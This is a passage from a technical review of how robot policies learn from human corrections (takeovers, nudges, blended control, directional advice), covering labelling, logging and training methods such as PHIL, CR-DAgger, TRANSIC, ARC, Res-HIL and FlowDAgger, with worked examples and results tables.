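$$J(\theta) = \sum_t \theta^\top \phi(x_t, u_t) + h_{\text{final}}(x_{T+1})$$

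Here $x_t$ is the robot's state, $u_t$ its control input, $\phi$ the list of features and $\theta$ the weights. The last term is a cost on the robot's final state.

A correction $a$ only has to point in a direction that would initially lower the operator's true cost:

$$\langle -\nabla J(\theta^*),\, a \rangle > 0$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the weights that match what the operator wants. Half of all possible corrections satisfy this. Earlier methods required the corrected motion itself to have a lower cost, which becomes harder as the robot improves. If the cost grows equally on both sides of +4 mm, a robot at +10 mm improves with any reduction of less than 12 mm. At +5 mm, only a reduction of less than 2 mm helps. A minus is correct in both cases.

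Each correction also rules out some of the possible weights, an approach called a cutting-plane method. With two weights, every possible pair is a point on a sheet of paper. The robot plans with one of these points, and the operator's correction defines a straight line through it. The true weights lie on one side of the line, so the algorithm discards the other side and chooses its next guess from what is left. With more weights, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

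A guess near the edge of the remaining region could lead to a cut that removes almost nothing, so the algorithm finds the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region and plans with the weights at its centre. By a known theorem, each cut then leaves at most $1 - 1/r$ of the volume, where $r$ is now the number of weights. With four weights, each correction removes at least a quarter of the remaining volume, and less than 6% of the original volume is left after ten corrections.

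This is the basis for Jin and colleagues' claim that the method converges on the true objective. But a small volume doesn't guarantee a good guess for every weight, because the region can be long and thin. The claim also assumes that the features can express what the operator wants and that no cut is wrong. One wrong cut can permanently remove the true weights, whereas in COACH a later plus can undo a mistaken minus. The robot can reduce this risk by averaging several corrections before making a cut.

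In simulation, the method recovered the true weights for a pendulum with four weights and a two-joint arm with five. The algorithm's limits were 55 corrections for the pendulum and 83 for the arm. The simulated corrections were only signs, plus or minus, taken from the true cost. When corrections on the pendulum were too large, a method that learned from their size became worse again after about 30 rounds. Jin and colleagues also tested their method on a real quadrotor and with people playing two human-robot games. They report that it succeeded more often than existing methods, with fewer corrections.

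### Where a direction is too little

The most obvious limit is the number of axes. Suppose the right correction is −6 mm on one axis and −1 mm on another. If the operator presses minus on both, the advice points diagonally, about 36° from the right direction. CLIC's cone would need an opening angle of at least 71° to include the right direction, but the direction-only experiments used 30°. If the operator presses minus only on the first axis, the advice is about 9° off, but the operator then has to judge which errors are worth correcting. With six or more axes, most people will probably correct one or two at a time.

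This is worse for a robot hand, because its joints have to move in proportion. Pressing "close" for every finger doesn't specify that the thumb should move a little and the index finger a lot. The hand in the ball-catching test had only one control, from open to closed. For a hand with 20 joints, it makes more sense to give the operator a few combined signals, such as "pinch harder", much as the racing game combined accelerator and brake, but the operator then can't correct a finger that is wrong in a way those signals don't cover.

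Fast motion is a problem mainly when an error must be corrected immediately. COACH can update the policy before the next command, but an operator who takes a second or two to react is too late to save a slipping cup. The ball-catching robot could learn from late advice because the ball kept swinging and the same situation recurred. For rare or damaging failures, the operator also needs to be able to take over or trigger an emergency stop.

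Tasks with several good solutions need a policy that can represent more than one of them. If an operator presses left to avoid a box in one attempt and right in the next, COACH's updates can cancel out and leave the robot heading for the box. A Gaussian policy trained with CLIC can fail in the same way. The nut task has several valid solutions, which may be why the Gaussian version succeeded 6.5% of the time while the energy-based version reached 94%. The energy-based policy is slower. It takes 28.6 milliseconds to choose an action, compared with 1.1 for the Gaussian policy, and each training step takes about 16 times as long. CLIC's convergence proof covers only tasks where the good actions form one connected group. An operator who teaches with plus and minus keys should therefore guide the robot round the box the same way every time.

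## What each kind of recording lets the learner attribute to the human

A correction can give the learner up to four pieces of information: that the policy was wrong, when it was going wrong, which way its command should change, and what the right command was. No mode supplies all four without assumptions about the operator. If those assumptions are too strong, the learner will copy actions the operator never intended, such as a counter-push or one of the policy's own errors.

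### Four things a correction can reveal

Any correction suggests that the operator was unhappy with the policy. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) point out in *MILE* that a takeover also depends on what the operator expects the robot to do, because the operator has to decide before seeing its next action. The operator may therefore take over when the policy was about to recover by itself.

The start of a correction shows roughly when things were going wrong, but the last command before it isn't necessarily the bad one. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. They trained a separate reference policy for each task, along with an estimate of how promising each state and action was, to judge each moment. The robot's individual actions looked about as good just before an intervention as at other times, but its progress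 over several steps had stalled or reversed. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) describes operators taking over when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck in the task and handing back control once it is through. The start and end of a takeover can therefore mark out the difficult part.

A nudge shows directly which way the command should change. A takeover shows this only if the log also contains the shadow prediction, because the operator's +4 mm is a reduction only when compared with the policy's +10 mm.

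Only a takeover records a complete human command that doesn't depend on the policy's share of control, but even that command may not be the best one. The reference policy rated the interventions that Teegavarapu and colleagues collected as worse than ordinary human demonstrations. The robots' final policies also chose different actions than the humans did in the same states, sometimes because the policies had converged on another solution, such as grasping an object from the other side. These estimates come from a learned policy, which may undervalue a good human strategy that it never tried, but they are a reason not to treat every takeover as a perfect demonstration.

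| Mode | Policy was wrong | When | Which way to change | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full takeover | Yes, if the operator predicted the policy correctly | Roughly | Only with a shadow prediction | Yes, if the operator is skilled and past the handover |
| Residual correction | Yes | Roughly | Yes | Policy action plus nudge, if the nudge was large enough |
| Blended control | Yes | Roughly | Executed action minus policy action | Executed action, if the operator compensated fully |
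| Directional advice | Yes | Roughly | Yes, on the axes the operator chose | No |

### Labels for the running example

In the single-axis example, the policy commands +10 mm and the right move is +4 mm. Suppose the operator corrects this error and, after retraining, the policy commands +6 mm in the same state. Only some labels from the old log still hold.

| Mode | Human command | Executed action | Usable label | With the policy now at +6 mm |
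|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full takeover | +4 mm | +4 mm | +4 mm | Still +4 mm |
| Residual correction | −6 mm | +4 mm | +4 mm, or −6 mm for the old policy | Adding −6 mm gives 0 |
| Blended control, α = 0.5 | −2 mm | +4 mm | +4 mm | Still +4 mm |
| Directional advice | minus | +10 mm | Less than +10 mm | Still less than +10 mm |

The takeover label is the simplest, because the policy's own proposal played no part in it.

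The nudge of −6 mm is the difference between the right action and one particular policy's action. If the learner adds it to the improved policy's +6 mm, the gripper doesn't move. The correct adjustment is now −2 mm. Engineers can calculate this by subtracting the new policy's action from the old executed action, but only if the log contains the executed action or the old policy's action. A residual policy is therefore specific to the base policy whose errors it learned to correct. Whoever updates the base policy has to recompute the residuals or collect new ones.

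In the blend, the human command of −2 mm is a bad target. The operator entered it to cancel part of the policy's contribution, and a policy that learned to copy it would move the gripper backwards. The size of the error depends on the arbitration weight at that moment. The command would be −20 mm if the policy had 80% of the control, but about +3.3 mm, close to the right move, if it had only 10%. The executed +4 mm is usable in all three cases.

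The minus also survives the policy's improvement, provided the learner stores it together with the +10 mm it referred to.

### When the executed action contains the policy's error

The executed action in a blend is a good label only if the operator pushed hard enough to get the motion they wanted. Suppose the operator simply commands the right move of +4 mm. With equal shares, the robot moves +7 mm, and a learner that trains on this action credits the human with 3 mm of the policy's error. If $a^*$ is the right action and the operator commands exactly that, the executed action is

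$$a^{\text{exec}} = a^* + \alpha\,(a^{\text{pol}} - a^*)$$

A blended action retains the policy's error in proportion to the policy's share of control. Retraining on blended actions can still help. If the policy has half the control and learns these actions exactly, and the operator keeps commanding +4 mm, the policy's command falls from +10 to +7, then to +5.5 and +4.75 mm. But an operator who ignores errors below 2 mm will stop correcting at +5.5 mm, which leaves an error of 1.5 mm. With 80% of the control, the policy would need seven rounds instead of two to get that close.

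The same thing happens on axes that the operator isn't touching. Suppose the operator slides the gripper sideways while the policy lowers it too fast. The executed action combines the operator's correction with the policy's error, and both are in a segment marked as a human intervention. If training gives such segments extra weight, it also reinforces the fast descent. A nudge has this problem whenever the learner trains on the executed action.

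A log of the human command on each axis at least shows which parts of the motion the operator influenced. The lack of a command on the other axes is still ambiguous, because the operator may have left them alone on purpose or may not have noticed an error.

### BlenDAgger's label test

Smith and colleagues compared the two possible labels for a blended action in their simulated coffee-making task. In both versions, the robot executed blended actions while the operator corrected it. They trained one policy on the executed actions and the other on only the human part. It is unclear from the description whether the human part is the operator's raw command or that command multiplied by the human's share. In the running example, the raw command would be −2 mm and the multiplied one −1 mm, and both would move the gripper backwards.

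| Training target | Success after round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed blend | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Human command | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The executed blend did better in every round, as the example suggests, but the evidence is modest. In the last round the gap was 4 percentage points, equal to the standard deviation Smith and colleagues report for the executed blend across three training runs. They report no spread for the human-command version. Each success rate comes from 100 attempts, so chance could easily produce a gap of this size.

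The first round isn't conclusive either, because two variants with simpler arbitration functions also scored 0.00 after training on executed blends. The second round is the most convincing, because all seven simpler variants scored between 0.09 and 0.18, above the 0.05 for human commands. But by the third round, none of them did better than the human-command version.

One likely reason for the small gap is that the arbitration function gives the policy very little control when the operator pushes firmly or in another direction, so the human command and the executed action are nearly the same at those moments. A fixed half-and-half blend would be a harder test of the labels, because the operator would have to counter the policy's half of the control in every correction.

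### Finding the moment before a correction

A robot working alone has to detect trouble before anyone corrects it. Singh and colleagues trained a detector on the timing of nudges so that their residual policy would switch on only when the base policy was likely to need correcting.

Singh and colleagues trained a second detector on the five states just before each correction, with states well away from any correction as examples of normal operation. They left out the states during the correction, even though these were already marked in the log, because the operator has moved the arm by then and the states may not resemble any that the robot reaches by itself.

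They then ran the base policy ten times without an operator. The detector trained on states during corrections never fired, but the one trained on the states just before them fired in all ten runs.

These figures count activations, not successful runs, and a detector that fired constantly would also score ten out of ten. Later practice runs provide better evidence that this one was selective, since it was active for 8.5% of the time steps in the marker task and 21.3% in the cup task. On marker runs held back from training, however, it caught only 17 of 36 corrections before they began. It also learned when particular operators tend to step in, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that another operator's timing could produce a different detector.

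The frames before a correction can do harm if the learner uses them as examples of good behaviour. When Xu and colleagues trained a residual policy to flip books, training more often on the moments just after a correction began improved the policy, but success fell when they also gave extra weight to the moments just before. Most of those earlier frames were labelled "no correction", although the operator was probably already seeing signs of failure. This is another reason to give the last seconds before a correction their own label.

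### Pairing shadow predictions with corrections

Jiang and colleagues use their shadow predictions as training data in PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop). The operator wears a headset that shows the policy's planned motion in the workspace, and can take over when the plan looks wrong and hand back control when it looks right again.

Each shadow prediction is a chunk of 30 commands. The software stores it as the rejected chunk and the next 30 executed actions as the preferred chunk. Both chunks start from the same physical state and cover the same 1.5 seconds. The prediction counts as rejected because the operator chose to stay in control.

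PHIL makes an exception for the prediction on display when the operator lets go, which it treats as accepted and doesn't use as a rejected example. The software also drops a pair if the recording ends before all 30 executed actions are available.

Suppose the policy makes predictions at steps 0, 10, 20 and so on, and the operator has control from step 12 until letting go at step 47. Predictions at steps 20, 30 and 40 fall within the takeover. PHIL excludes the one at step 40, because it was on display at release, and forms two pairs:

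| Rejected prediction | Preferred executed actions | Human steps | Policy steps after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made at step 20 | Steps 20–49 | 27 | 3 |
| Made at step 30 | Steps 30–59 | 17 | 13 |

The second preferred chunk contains 13 actions by the policy. Ten of them, from step 50 on, come from a prediction made after the operator let go, and the operator approved those only by not taking over again. Including the policy's actions lets a takeover shorter than 1.5 seconds produce a complete pair, but it also means the preferred chunk is not purely human.

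A pair of proposed and executed motions lets the learner infer that the executed one was better in that state. The human's +4 mm only has to be better than the policy's +10 mm, not perfect. The pair doesn't show which of the 30 proposed commands was at fault, so a chunk that is sensible except for its ending counts as rejected as a whole.

The preview makes the rejection more credible than it would be in an ordinary takeover, where the operator can't see the shadow prediction. Even so, an operator may notice that the plan is fine again but keep control because finishing the movement is easier than handing it back. PHIL would record those acceptable predictions as rejected. Asking operators to let go as soon as the preview is acceptable should reduce this error.

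### When no correction means approval

Most steps in a log usually go uncorrected. If no correction means approval, each of these steps gives the learner a label with no extra effort from the human. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) builds a method on this idea. It assumes that the expert considers some region of states and actions good enough, and leaves the robot alone while it stays there, even if they would have acted differently. It also assumes that the expert takes over as soon as the robot leaves the region, and brings it back.

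For each takeover, the method labels the early part of the robot's run as good enough, the last part before the takeover as bad, and the expert's actions as examples to imitate. It can also label the first part of the expert's run as bad, because the robot is still in a poor state even though the expert is doing the right thing. The learner fits a score that stays below a threshold for good-enough actions and above it for bad ones, and that ranks the expert's action best wherever the expert was in control.

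When an operator doesn't intervene, the learner can infer that the action was good enough, but not that it was ideal. If the policy commands +5 mm where +4 mm would be ideal, most operators won't intervene. A learner that treats the lack of intervention as a demonstration will try to reproduce +5 mm. The method of Spencer and colleagues only places +5 mm on the acceptable side of the threshold, so the policy is free to move to +4 mm.

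Spencer and colleagues define the bad stretch as a fraction of the robot's run. At 10%, it covers one second of a ten-second run but six seconds of a one-minute run. A window measured in seconds is safer here too, because the operator reacts no more slowly in the longer run.

Silence is less informative when correcting takes effort. Korkmaz and Bıyık include this in their model of when people intervene:

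$$P(\text{intervene}) = \Phi(\Delta - c)$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much better the operator's own action would be than the action they expect from the robot, $c$ is the effort of intervening, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the robot is heading for a glass jar at the edge of a counter, the possible damage makes $\Delta$ large. If the jar is plastic, the same bad motion may not be worth the effort of intervening.

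A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the policy errs in 20% of its steps, $\Delta$ is 3 in those steps and 0 in the others, and the operator's expectations are accurate. The last row adds inattention, which isn't part of the model.

| Operator | Chance of correcting a bad step | Share of uncorrected steps that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive, low effort ($c = 1$) | 98% | 0.7% |
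| Attentive, high effort ($c = 3$) | 50% | 11% |
| Low effort, looks away half the time | 49% | 12% |

If the operator is attentive and the interface is easy to use, a lack of corrections is strong evidence of approval. The evidence is weaker if the operator is reluctant to intervene or isn't paying attention. These two cases look almost the same in the log, so the learner can't tell from the missing corrections whether the operator found the interface tiring or was checking their phone. A lack of corrections should also count for less when two people have to align a motion-capture suit before every takeover than when the operator already has a hand on the robot.

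In a study with ten people on a real robot, Korkmaz and Bıyık's model predicted interventions better than a neural-network classifier or a rule that always predicted no intervention. The researchers set the model's effort term by hand for each task, with values from 3 to 150, partly because the scale of the other term varies between tasks, so the effort term doesn't directly measure reluctance. They also acknowledge that the model considers only the current state, although people may wait for the robot to fail in a recoverable way before stepping in, and that it assumes people predict the robot accurately. An operator who trusts a bad policy too much will fail to intervene because they wrongly expect the robot to succeed.

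Teegavarapu and colleagues' finding about stalled progress suggests that people judge the robot over several steps. If so, an operator's silence at one step doesn't mean they approve of that particular command. It's safer to read a long uncorrected stretch that ends in success as approval of the motion as a whole.

Xu and colleagues tried two ways to teach their residual policy when to do nothing. The first was to label every uncorrected moment with an adjustment of zero. For the second, the operator held the handle throughout 15 of the 50 correction episodes and marked each of those episodes entirely as a correction, even where the push was small or zero. A zero then meant that someone with a hand on the robot had chosen not to push. The first approach worked better for flipping books, where the base policy succeeded 40% of the time, and the second worked better for fitting a belt, where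 the base policy succeeded 20% of the time. Two tasks aren't much evidence, but the pattern makes sense, because the more often a policy is wrong, the less safe it is to assume that an uncorrected step was right.

### A logging checklist

Storage is usually cheaper than repeating a collection session, so it pays to log more than the current training method needs. These records keep the labels in this section available:

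| Record | What it is needed for |
|---|---|
| Timestamps from one shared clock | Measuring delays and choosing windows in seconds |
| The observations and instruction that the policy received | Attaching each label to the input the learner will use |
| Every predicted chunk, its query time and the policy version, including during takeovers | Finding the direction of a takeover and tying each nudge to its base policy |
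| The human command on each axis, with units and scale factors, and contact forces where available | Separating human input from the policy's contribution |
| The arbitration weight for each group of axes, after smoothing | Interpreting a counter-push in a blend |
| The executed action after controller limits, and the measured pose | Training on the motion that took place |
| The start, end and mode of each correction | Marking the seconds before it and any policy actions after it |
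| Complete episodes, including uncorrected stretches and the final outcome | Checking whether silence coincided with success |
| Who the operator was, their instructions on when to intervene, and whether they could see the policy's plan | Comparing corrections from different people and sessions |
| Periods when the operator wasn't watching or couldn't intervene | Excluding silence that can't mean approval |

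Before the first long session, someone should record a short correction in each mode and try to reconstruct the executed action from the other columns. Uncorrected runs that ended in failure are also worth reviewing early, because if there are many, the learner shouldn't treat the lack of a correction as approval.

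## Turning corrections into a policy update

With a log of both what the operator did and what the policy proposed, engineers can fine-tune the whole policy, train a residual policy on top of a frozen one, or teach the policy to prefer the executed motions over the rejected ones. They can also let the robot practise with reinforcement learning. A newer option converts each correction into a change in the random noise from which a generative policy produces its actions.

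| Training method | What it needs from a correction | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the whole policy | A complete action: a takeover command, or the executed action of a nudge or blend | Preferably the original demonstrations |
| Residual policy | The corrected action minus the base policy's action | The same base policy at run time |
| Preference learning | The executed chunk and the shadow prediction from the same state | The original demonstrations |
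| Reinforcement learning | Timing, direction or a complete action, depending on the method | A reward for each attempt, and practice time |
| Steering the noise | A complete corrected action chunk | A diffusion or flow-matching base policy |

Directional advice gives a complete action only if someone guesses the size of the correction, so it suits COACH and CLIC better than it suits most of the other methods.

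### Fine-tuning the whole policy

Fine-tuning continues the base policy's training with the corrected actions as labels. Because every weight can change, a few corrections can make a large difference. In one test by Jiang and colleagues, a pretrained vision-language-action model had to open a drawer, put a lemon inside and close the drawer. After training on 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations, it completed the whole task in 0%, 4% and 0% of attempts, respectively. HG-DAgger with five correction episodes raised these rates to 68%, 56% and 80%.

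They kept the original demonstrations in the training data. Fine-tuning on corrections alone is riskier. *TRANSIC* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that it led to large motions and even caused the policy to collapse, and the policies that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned this way did worse than the base policy. Retraining from scratch on both demonstrations and corrections was stable, but 50 correction episodes had little influence alongside 150 demonstrations.

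Correcting a policy on one task can also make it forget others. In *FlowDAgger*, Murray, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in simulation with π0.5. They adapted the policy to a hammering task, then tested it on five other tasks it had already mastered.

| Method | Hammering | Mean of five other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 40% | 96% |
| Full fine-tuning on 50 hammering demonstrations | 80% | 2% |
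| LoRA, trained on corrections | 68% | 30% |
| Residual policy, trained on corrections | 56% | 69% |
| FlowDAgger, trained on corrections | 84% | 88% |

LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights inside the network instead of changing all the existing ones, did not prevent forgetting. FlowDAgger changes only the noise that the policy starts from, and it kept most of the old skills, although success at a pushing task fell from 96% to 56%. Forgetting matters a great deal if the same policy also has to do the other five tasks, but it may not matter for a robot that does only one job.

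The residual policy's losses are more surprising because its base policy hadn't changed. With the residual policy, success on the pushing task fell from 96% to 8%. Freezing the base policy protects an old skill only if the small network stops adding adjustments when they aren't needed.

### Training a residual policy

A residual policy $r_\phi$ with a gate $g$ produces the action

$$a^{\text{exec}} = a^{\text{pol}} + g\, r_\phi(o)$$

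where $o$ is what the small network observes. When the gate is 0, the robot does exactly what the base policy commands. Without a gate, the network itself has to learn to output zero.

The residual policy in CR-DAgger, Xu and colleagues' system, has no separate gate. It has about 2 MB of trainable weights and reuses the base policy's frozen image encoder. The base policy predicts once a second, but the residual policy runs 50 times a second and outputs five adjustments at a time, which cover 0.1 seconds. It can therefore react to a slip or a collision without waiting for the base policy's next prediction.

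The network also receives force readings, which the base policy doesn't. Nine of the 15 numbers in each output describe a change of pose, and the other six describe the force and torque that contact should exert on the robot. The admittance controller uses both. The force output lets the network learn corrections that change only how hard the tool presses.

The training recipe has five steps:

1. Start with a base policy that already succeeds in at least 10–20% of attempts.
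2. Collect all the corrections, about 50 episodes, while that base policy runs unchanged.
3. Label the moments when nobody corrected the robot with an adjustment of zero. If the base policy usually fails, have the operator mark some whole episodes as corrections instead.
4. For a short period after each correction starts, sample the data four times as often as the rest.
5. Train the residual policy once, on the whole batch.

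When Xu and colleagues instead updated the residual policy after every ten episodes, the final version failed every time because the robot inserted its fingers too high above the book.

It is not yet clear in general whether the residual policy should take the base policy's action as an input. Adding that input raised success from 75% to 100% at flipping books but lowered it from 70% to 25% at fitting a belt. Training both versions from the same log takes no extra operator time, so it makes sense to try both.

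### Takeover data with a residual policy

Engineers can also train a residual policy on takeovers. In the running example, the label is the operator's +4 mm minus the policy's +10 mm, or −6 mm.

*TRANSIC*, an early example of this combination, trained base policies in simulation to assemble furniture and ran them on a real arm. When something went wrong, the researchers took over with a SpaceMouse. For each correction, they subtracted the robot's joint positions before the intervention from those after it, and trained a residual policy to predict the difference. A gate trained on the same data controlled when the residual policy was applied. They collected between 58 and 489 corrections per task.

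They then made the real setup differ from the simulation in five ways, for example by adding errors to the robot's perception or weakening its controller. TRANSIC succeeded in 77% of attempts on average, compared with 18% for IWR, which retrains the policy on takeovers and gives the interventions extra weight. The researchers say IWR did worse because it tended to erase what the policy had learned in simulation.

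A residual policy doesn't always have this advantage. In PHIL's carrot task, the robot puts a pot on the stove, places a carrot in it and closes the lid. Trained on ten demonstrations, the base policy completed the task in 4% of attempts. Jiang and colleagues then trained a residual policy and an HG-DAgger policy on the same reactive takeovers, in which the operator watched the robot without a preview of its plan. Both reached 24%. Both policies learned from only five correction episodes, and the HG-DAgger policy also trained on the original demonstrations, which probably limited forgetting.

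### Learning from preferred and rejected motions

PHIL's preference learning uses its pairs of a rejected prediction $A^-$ and an executed motion $A^+$. Let $\ell(A)$ be the policy's imitation loss on a chunk, which is low if the policy would readily produce that chunk. PHIL then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(A^-) - \ell(A^+)]\big)$$

together with the ordinary imitation loss on the original demonstrations. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the penalty reacts to the difference.

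Suppose the policy's loss is 0.5 on the executed motion and 0.2 on the rejected one, so it still favours its mistake. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 0.85. If training reverses the two losses, the penalty falls to 0.55. The penalty depends only on the difference between the losses, so the policy could also lower it by getting worse at both motions, as long as its loss rises more on the rejected one. The demonstrations in the training data counteract this.

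In the main comparison, PHIL had an average success rate of 70.3% and HG-DAgger 44.0%, both with a diffusion policy. The two differed in data as well as training method, because PHIL used proactive takeovers, made with a preview of the policy's plan, and HG-DAgger used reactive ones. Jiang and colleagues therefore also tested each training method on each kind of data, including a mix of two proactive and three reactive episodes.

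| Data and training method | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive, preference learning | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% | 54% |
| Proactive, imitation | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% | 40% |
| Reactive, preference learning | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 31% |
| Reactive, imitation | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% | 37% |
| Mixed, preference learning | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% | 12% |
| Mixed, imitation | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% | 52% |

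The first two rows are the fairest test of preference learning, because both methods learned from the same corrections. Preference learning did much better on the towel and the carrot, slightly better on the lemon and no better on the banana. Each figure comes from 25 attempts, so chance could explain the gap on any single task, but across all four tasks preference learning succeeded in 54 of 100 attempts and the other method in 40.

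The advantage disappeared with reactive data. On mixed data, preference learning did worse than on either kind alone, while imitation did better, with an average that almost equalled preference learning's best result. One possible reason for preference learning's drop is that a reactive takeover often begins by backing away from a mistake, while a proactive one continues with the task, so the two kinds of pair may encode opposite preferences in similar-looking states. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

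A team with proactive takeovers and shadow predictions therefore has good reason to try preference learning. Imitation is safer if the log mixes proactive and reactive takeovers.

Policies trained on reactive takeovers sometimes made recovery motions when nothing had gone wrong, such as backing off from a good grasp. Proactive data also reduced these unnecessary motions about tenfold, whichever training method the team used.

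### ARC: corrections limit the search and reward sets the adjustment

Imitation and preference learning both assume that the operator's motion is better than the policy's. Singh and colleagues' method, Adaptive Residual Correction (ARC), assumes less because it uses nudges only to limit a residual policy's search.

The gate is the detector trained on the states just before each nudge. It opens when the predicted chance of an upcoming correction passes a threshold. Singh and colleagues chose this threshold using attempts held back from training. The durations of the human corrections determine how long the gate takes to open and close, so it doesn't switch rapidly between the two.

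To find the directions, the software looks for patterns across the arm's seven joints. Suppose an operator's nudges always turn the elbow by three times as much as the wrist. A single number then describes each nudge, even though two joints move. For real nudges $r_1, \dots, r_N$, each a list of seven joint adjustments, the software computes

$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, r_i^\top$$

and keeps the leading eigenvectors of $M$, which are the joint combinations that account for most of the nudges' squared size. The usual version of this calculation first subtracts the average nudge. ARC doesn't, because zero has a physical meaning here. If every nudge turned the elbow by 2° the same way, subtracting the average would leave nothing.

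Three directions were enough to retain 97.3% of the squared correction magnitude for stacking trays. Two were enough to retain 96.0% for inserting a marker and 97.7% for stacking cups. Leaving out any one attempt hardly changed the directions.

The robot then practises by itself. At the start of each attempt, the software picks one of these directions and a sign, and adds the same adjustment whenever the gate is open. The size of the adjustment depends on how strongly the operator usually nudged in that direction. Keeping the adjustment constant throughout an attempt makes its effect on the outcome easier to identify. If random adjustments changed at every step, many would cancel out.

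Two networks learn from these attempts. A critic estimates how much reward an action will lead to, and an actor learns to output the two or three coefficients that the critic rates highest, with a penalty for large adjustments. The actor never trains on the operator's nudges as labels. Singh and colleagues ran two rounds of practice and training, then tested each method 12 times per task.

| Successes out of 12 | Trays | Marker | Cups |
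|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Residual policy that imitates the nudges | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| ARC | 12 | 7 | 8 |

Over the three tasks, the base policy succeeded in 12 of 36 attempts, the imitating policy in 11 and ARC in 27. Imitation made tray stacking worse. ARC's advantage over imitation is clear for the trays, but for the marker it is only two more successes.

Singh and colleagues conclude that a correction can show when and where to search even if its exact size isn't worth copying. But the imitating policy also differed from ARC in its search space, since it could adjust all seven joints freely. So they trained another imitating policy with the same directions and limits as ARC, and compared the two on 2,499 recorded states in which the gate was open. In the median state, the largest joint adjustment was 0.52° for imitation and 0.14° for ARC. The two pushed the same way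 along the main direction in only 38% of the states where the adjustments weren't trivial.

This shows that reward and imitation led to different adjustments within the same search space. It doesn't show which adjustments work better on the robot, because the check compared predictions, not successes. The restricted imitator also predicted held-out nudges poorly, reducing the error only from 1.98° to 1.90°. Eight to ten attempts may have been too little data for imitation, and copying the nudges could still work with more. ARC also had extra practice that the imitating policies didn't get.

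### Res-HIL: when reward needs imitation

*Res-HIL* (September 2026) trains its actor both by reinforcement learning on the task reward and by imitation of human takeovers. The imitation target is the human command minus the base policy's action, and a penalty again discourages large adjustments.

The timing of each takeover changes the reward too. The robot earns 10 points for a successful attempt and loses 2 for a failed one. It also loses 0.05 points for the action just before a takeover, and 0.03 and 0.018 for the two before it, so it learns to avoid situations in which the operator steps in. Only the first two takeovers in an attempt carry these penalties, so that they don't overwhelm the reward for success when an attempt is difficult. At seven actions a second, the penalties cover less than half a second, which is shorter than the two seconds that Liu and colleagues' operator took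 to react. Reinforcement learning can pass some of the penalty back to earlier actions.

The experiments compared Res-HIL with HIL-SERL, which also combines demonstrations, takeovers and reward but trains the whole policy without a frozen base. Both started with 20 demonstrations and had 20 minutes of training on the robot for the easy peg task and 45 minutes for the others.

| Task | Base policy | HIL-SERL | Res-HIL |
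|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in hole, easy | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| Peg in hole, hard | 28% | 94% | 96% |
| Lid into a vent opening | 44% | 84% | 100% |
| Cable routing, two cameras | 46% | 0% | 88% |
| Cable routing, three cameras | 70% | 0% | 100% |

On the peg tasks, the frozen base mainly saved time. After ten minutes on the hard version, Res-HIL succeeded in 64% of attempts and HIL-SERL in 30%. On the longer cable tasks, where the robot has to route a cable round an obstacle and then plug it in, HIL-SERL never succeeded.

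The lid task shows a typical risk of learning from reward. The robot was supposed to insert one edge of the lid and then the other, but HIL-SERL sometimes pushed the lid straight through the opening, which could damage the parts. Counting those attempts as successes would bring HIL-SERL's success rate to 100%. A policy that stays close to demonstrations is less likely to find such a shortcut, but it may also be slower. On the hard peg task, a successful attempt took 3.4 seconds with Res-HIL and 2.65 seconds with HIL-SERL.

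Res-HIL was tested on the easy peg task with one part removed at a time. Success reached 92% after 30 minutes without the penalty before takeovers, but only 20% without the imitation target, which is below the base policy's 36%.

ARC learns without imitation, while Res-HIL fails without it, possibly because ARC's search is narrower. ARC tries only two or three directions, and only when its gate is open, so it can find a useful adjustment quickly from reward alone. Res-HIL's residual policy can act at any moment and in any direction, and the human target gives it a starting point. A team that removes the imitation target from its own system should therefore restrict the search in some other way.

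Control rate matters as well. In *UniSteer*, Lu, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried HIL-SERL on a robot that runs at 30 commands a second and gets a reward only at the end of an attempt. HIL-SERL was so ineffective and unstable in early tests that they left it out of their comparison.

### Steering a generative policy through its noise

For a given observation, the starting noise determines the action chunk that a flow-matching policy produces. A small network can therefore control a large frozen policy by choosing the noise. But operators supply actions rather than noise, so the software has to work out which noise would have produced the operator's action.

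Murray and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both do this by running the policy's steps backwards. Each forward step adds a small movement to the current value $x_k$:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \Delta t\; v(x_k)$$

where $v$ is a velocity that the frozen network computes and $\Delta t$ is the step size. To go backwards, the software needs $x_k$, but the velocity depends on that same unknown value. It therefore guesses and refines the guess:

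$$x_k \leftarrow x_{k+1} - \Delta t\; v(x_k)$$

Suppose the step size is 0.1 and the velocity is $10 - x$, which pulls every value toward the policy's own action of +10 mm. The operator's action is +4 mm. With a first guess of 4, the formula gives 3.4, then 3.34, then 3.334, and settles at 3.333. The software repeats this for each of the policy's roughly ten steps to recover the starting noise.

Stopping after the first guess would be faster, but the errors accumulate. In a simulated assembly task, a noise network trained on these rough targets succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 64% for the unmodified base policy. With five refinements per step, success rose to 87%.

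FlowDAgger then trains the small network to predict the right noise from the observation. Half of each training batch comes from corrections and half from attempts in which the robot succeeded by itself, so that the network doesn't overfit to the few corrected states. The log therefore also has to include the noise behind each action in those successful attempts, which there is usually no reason to record.

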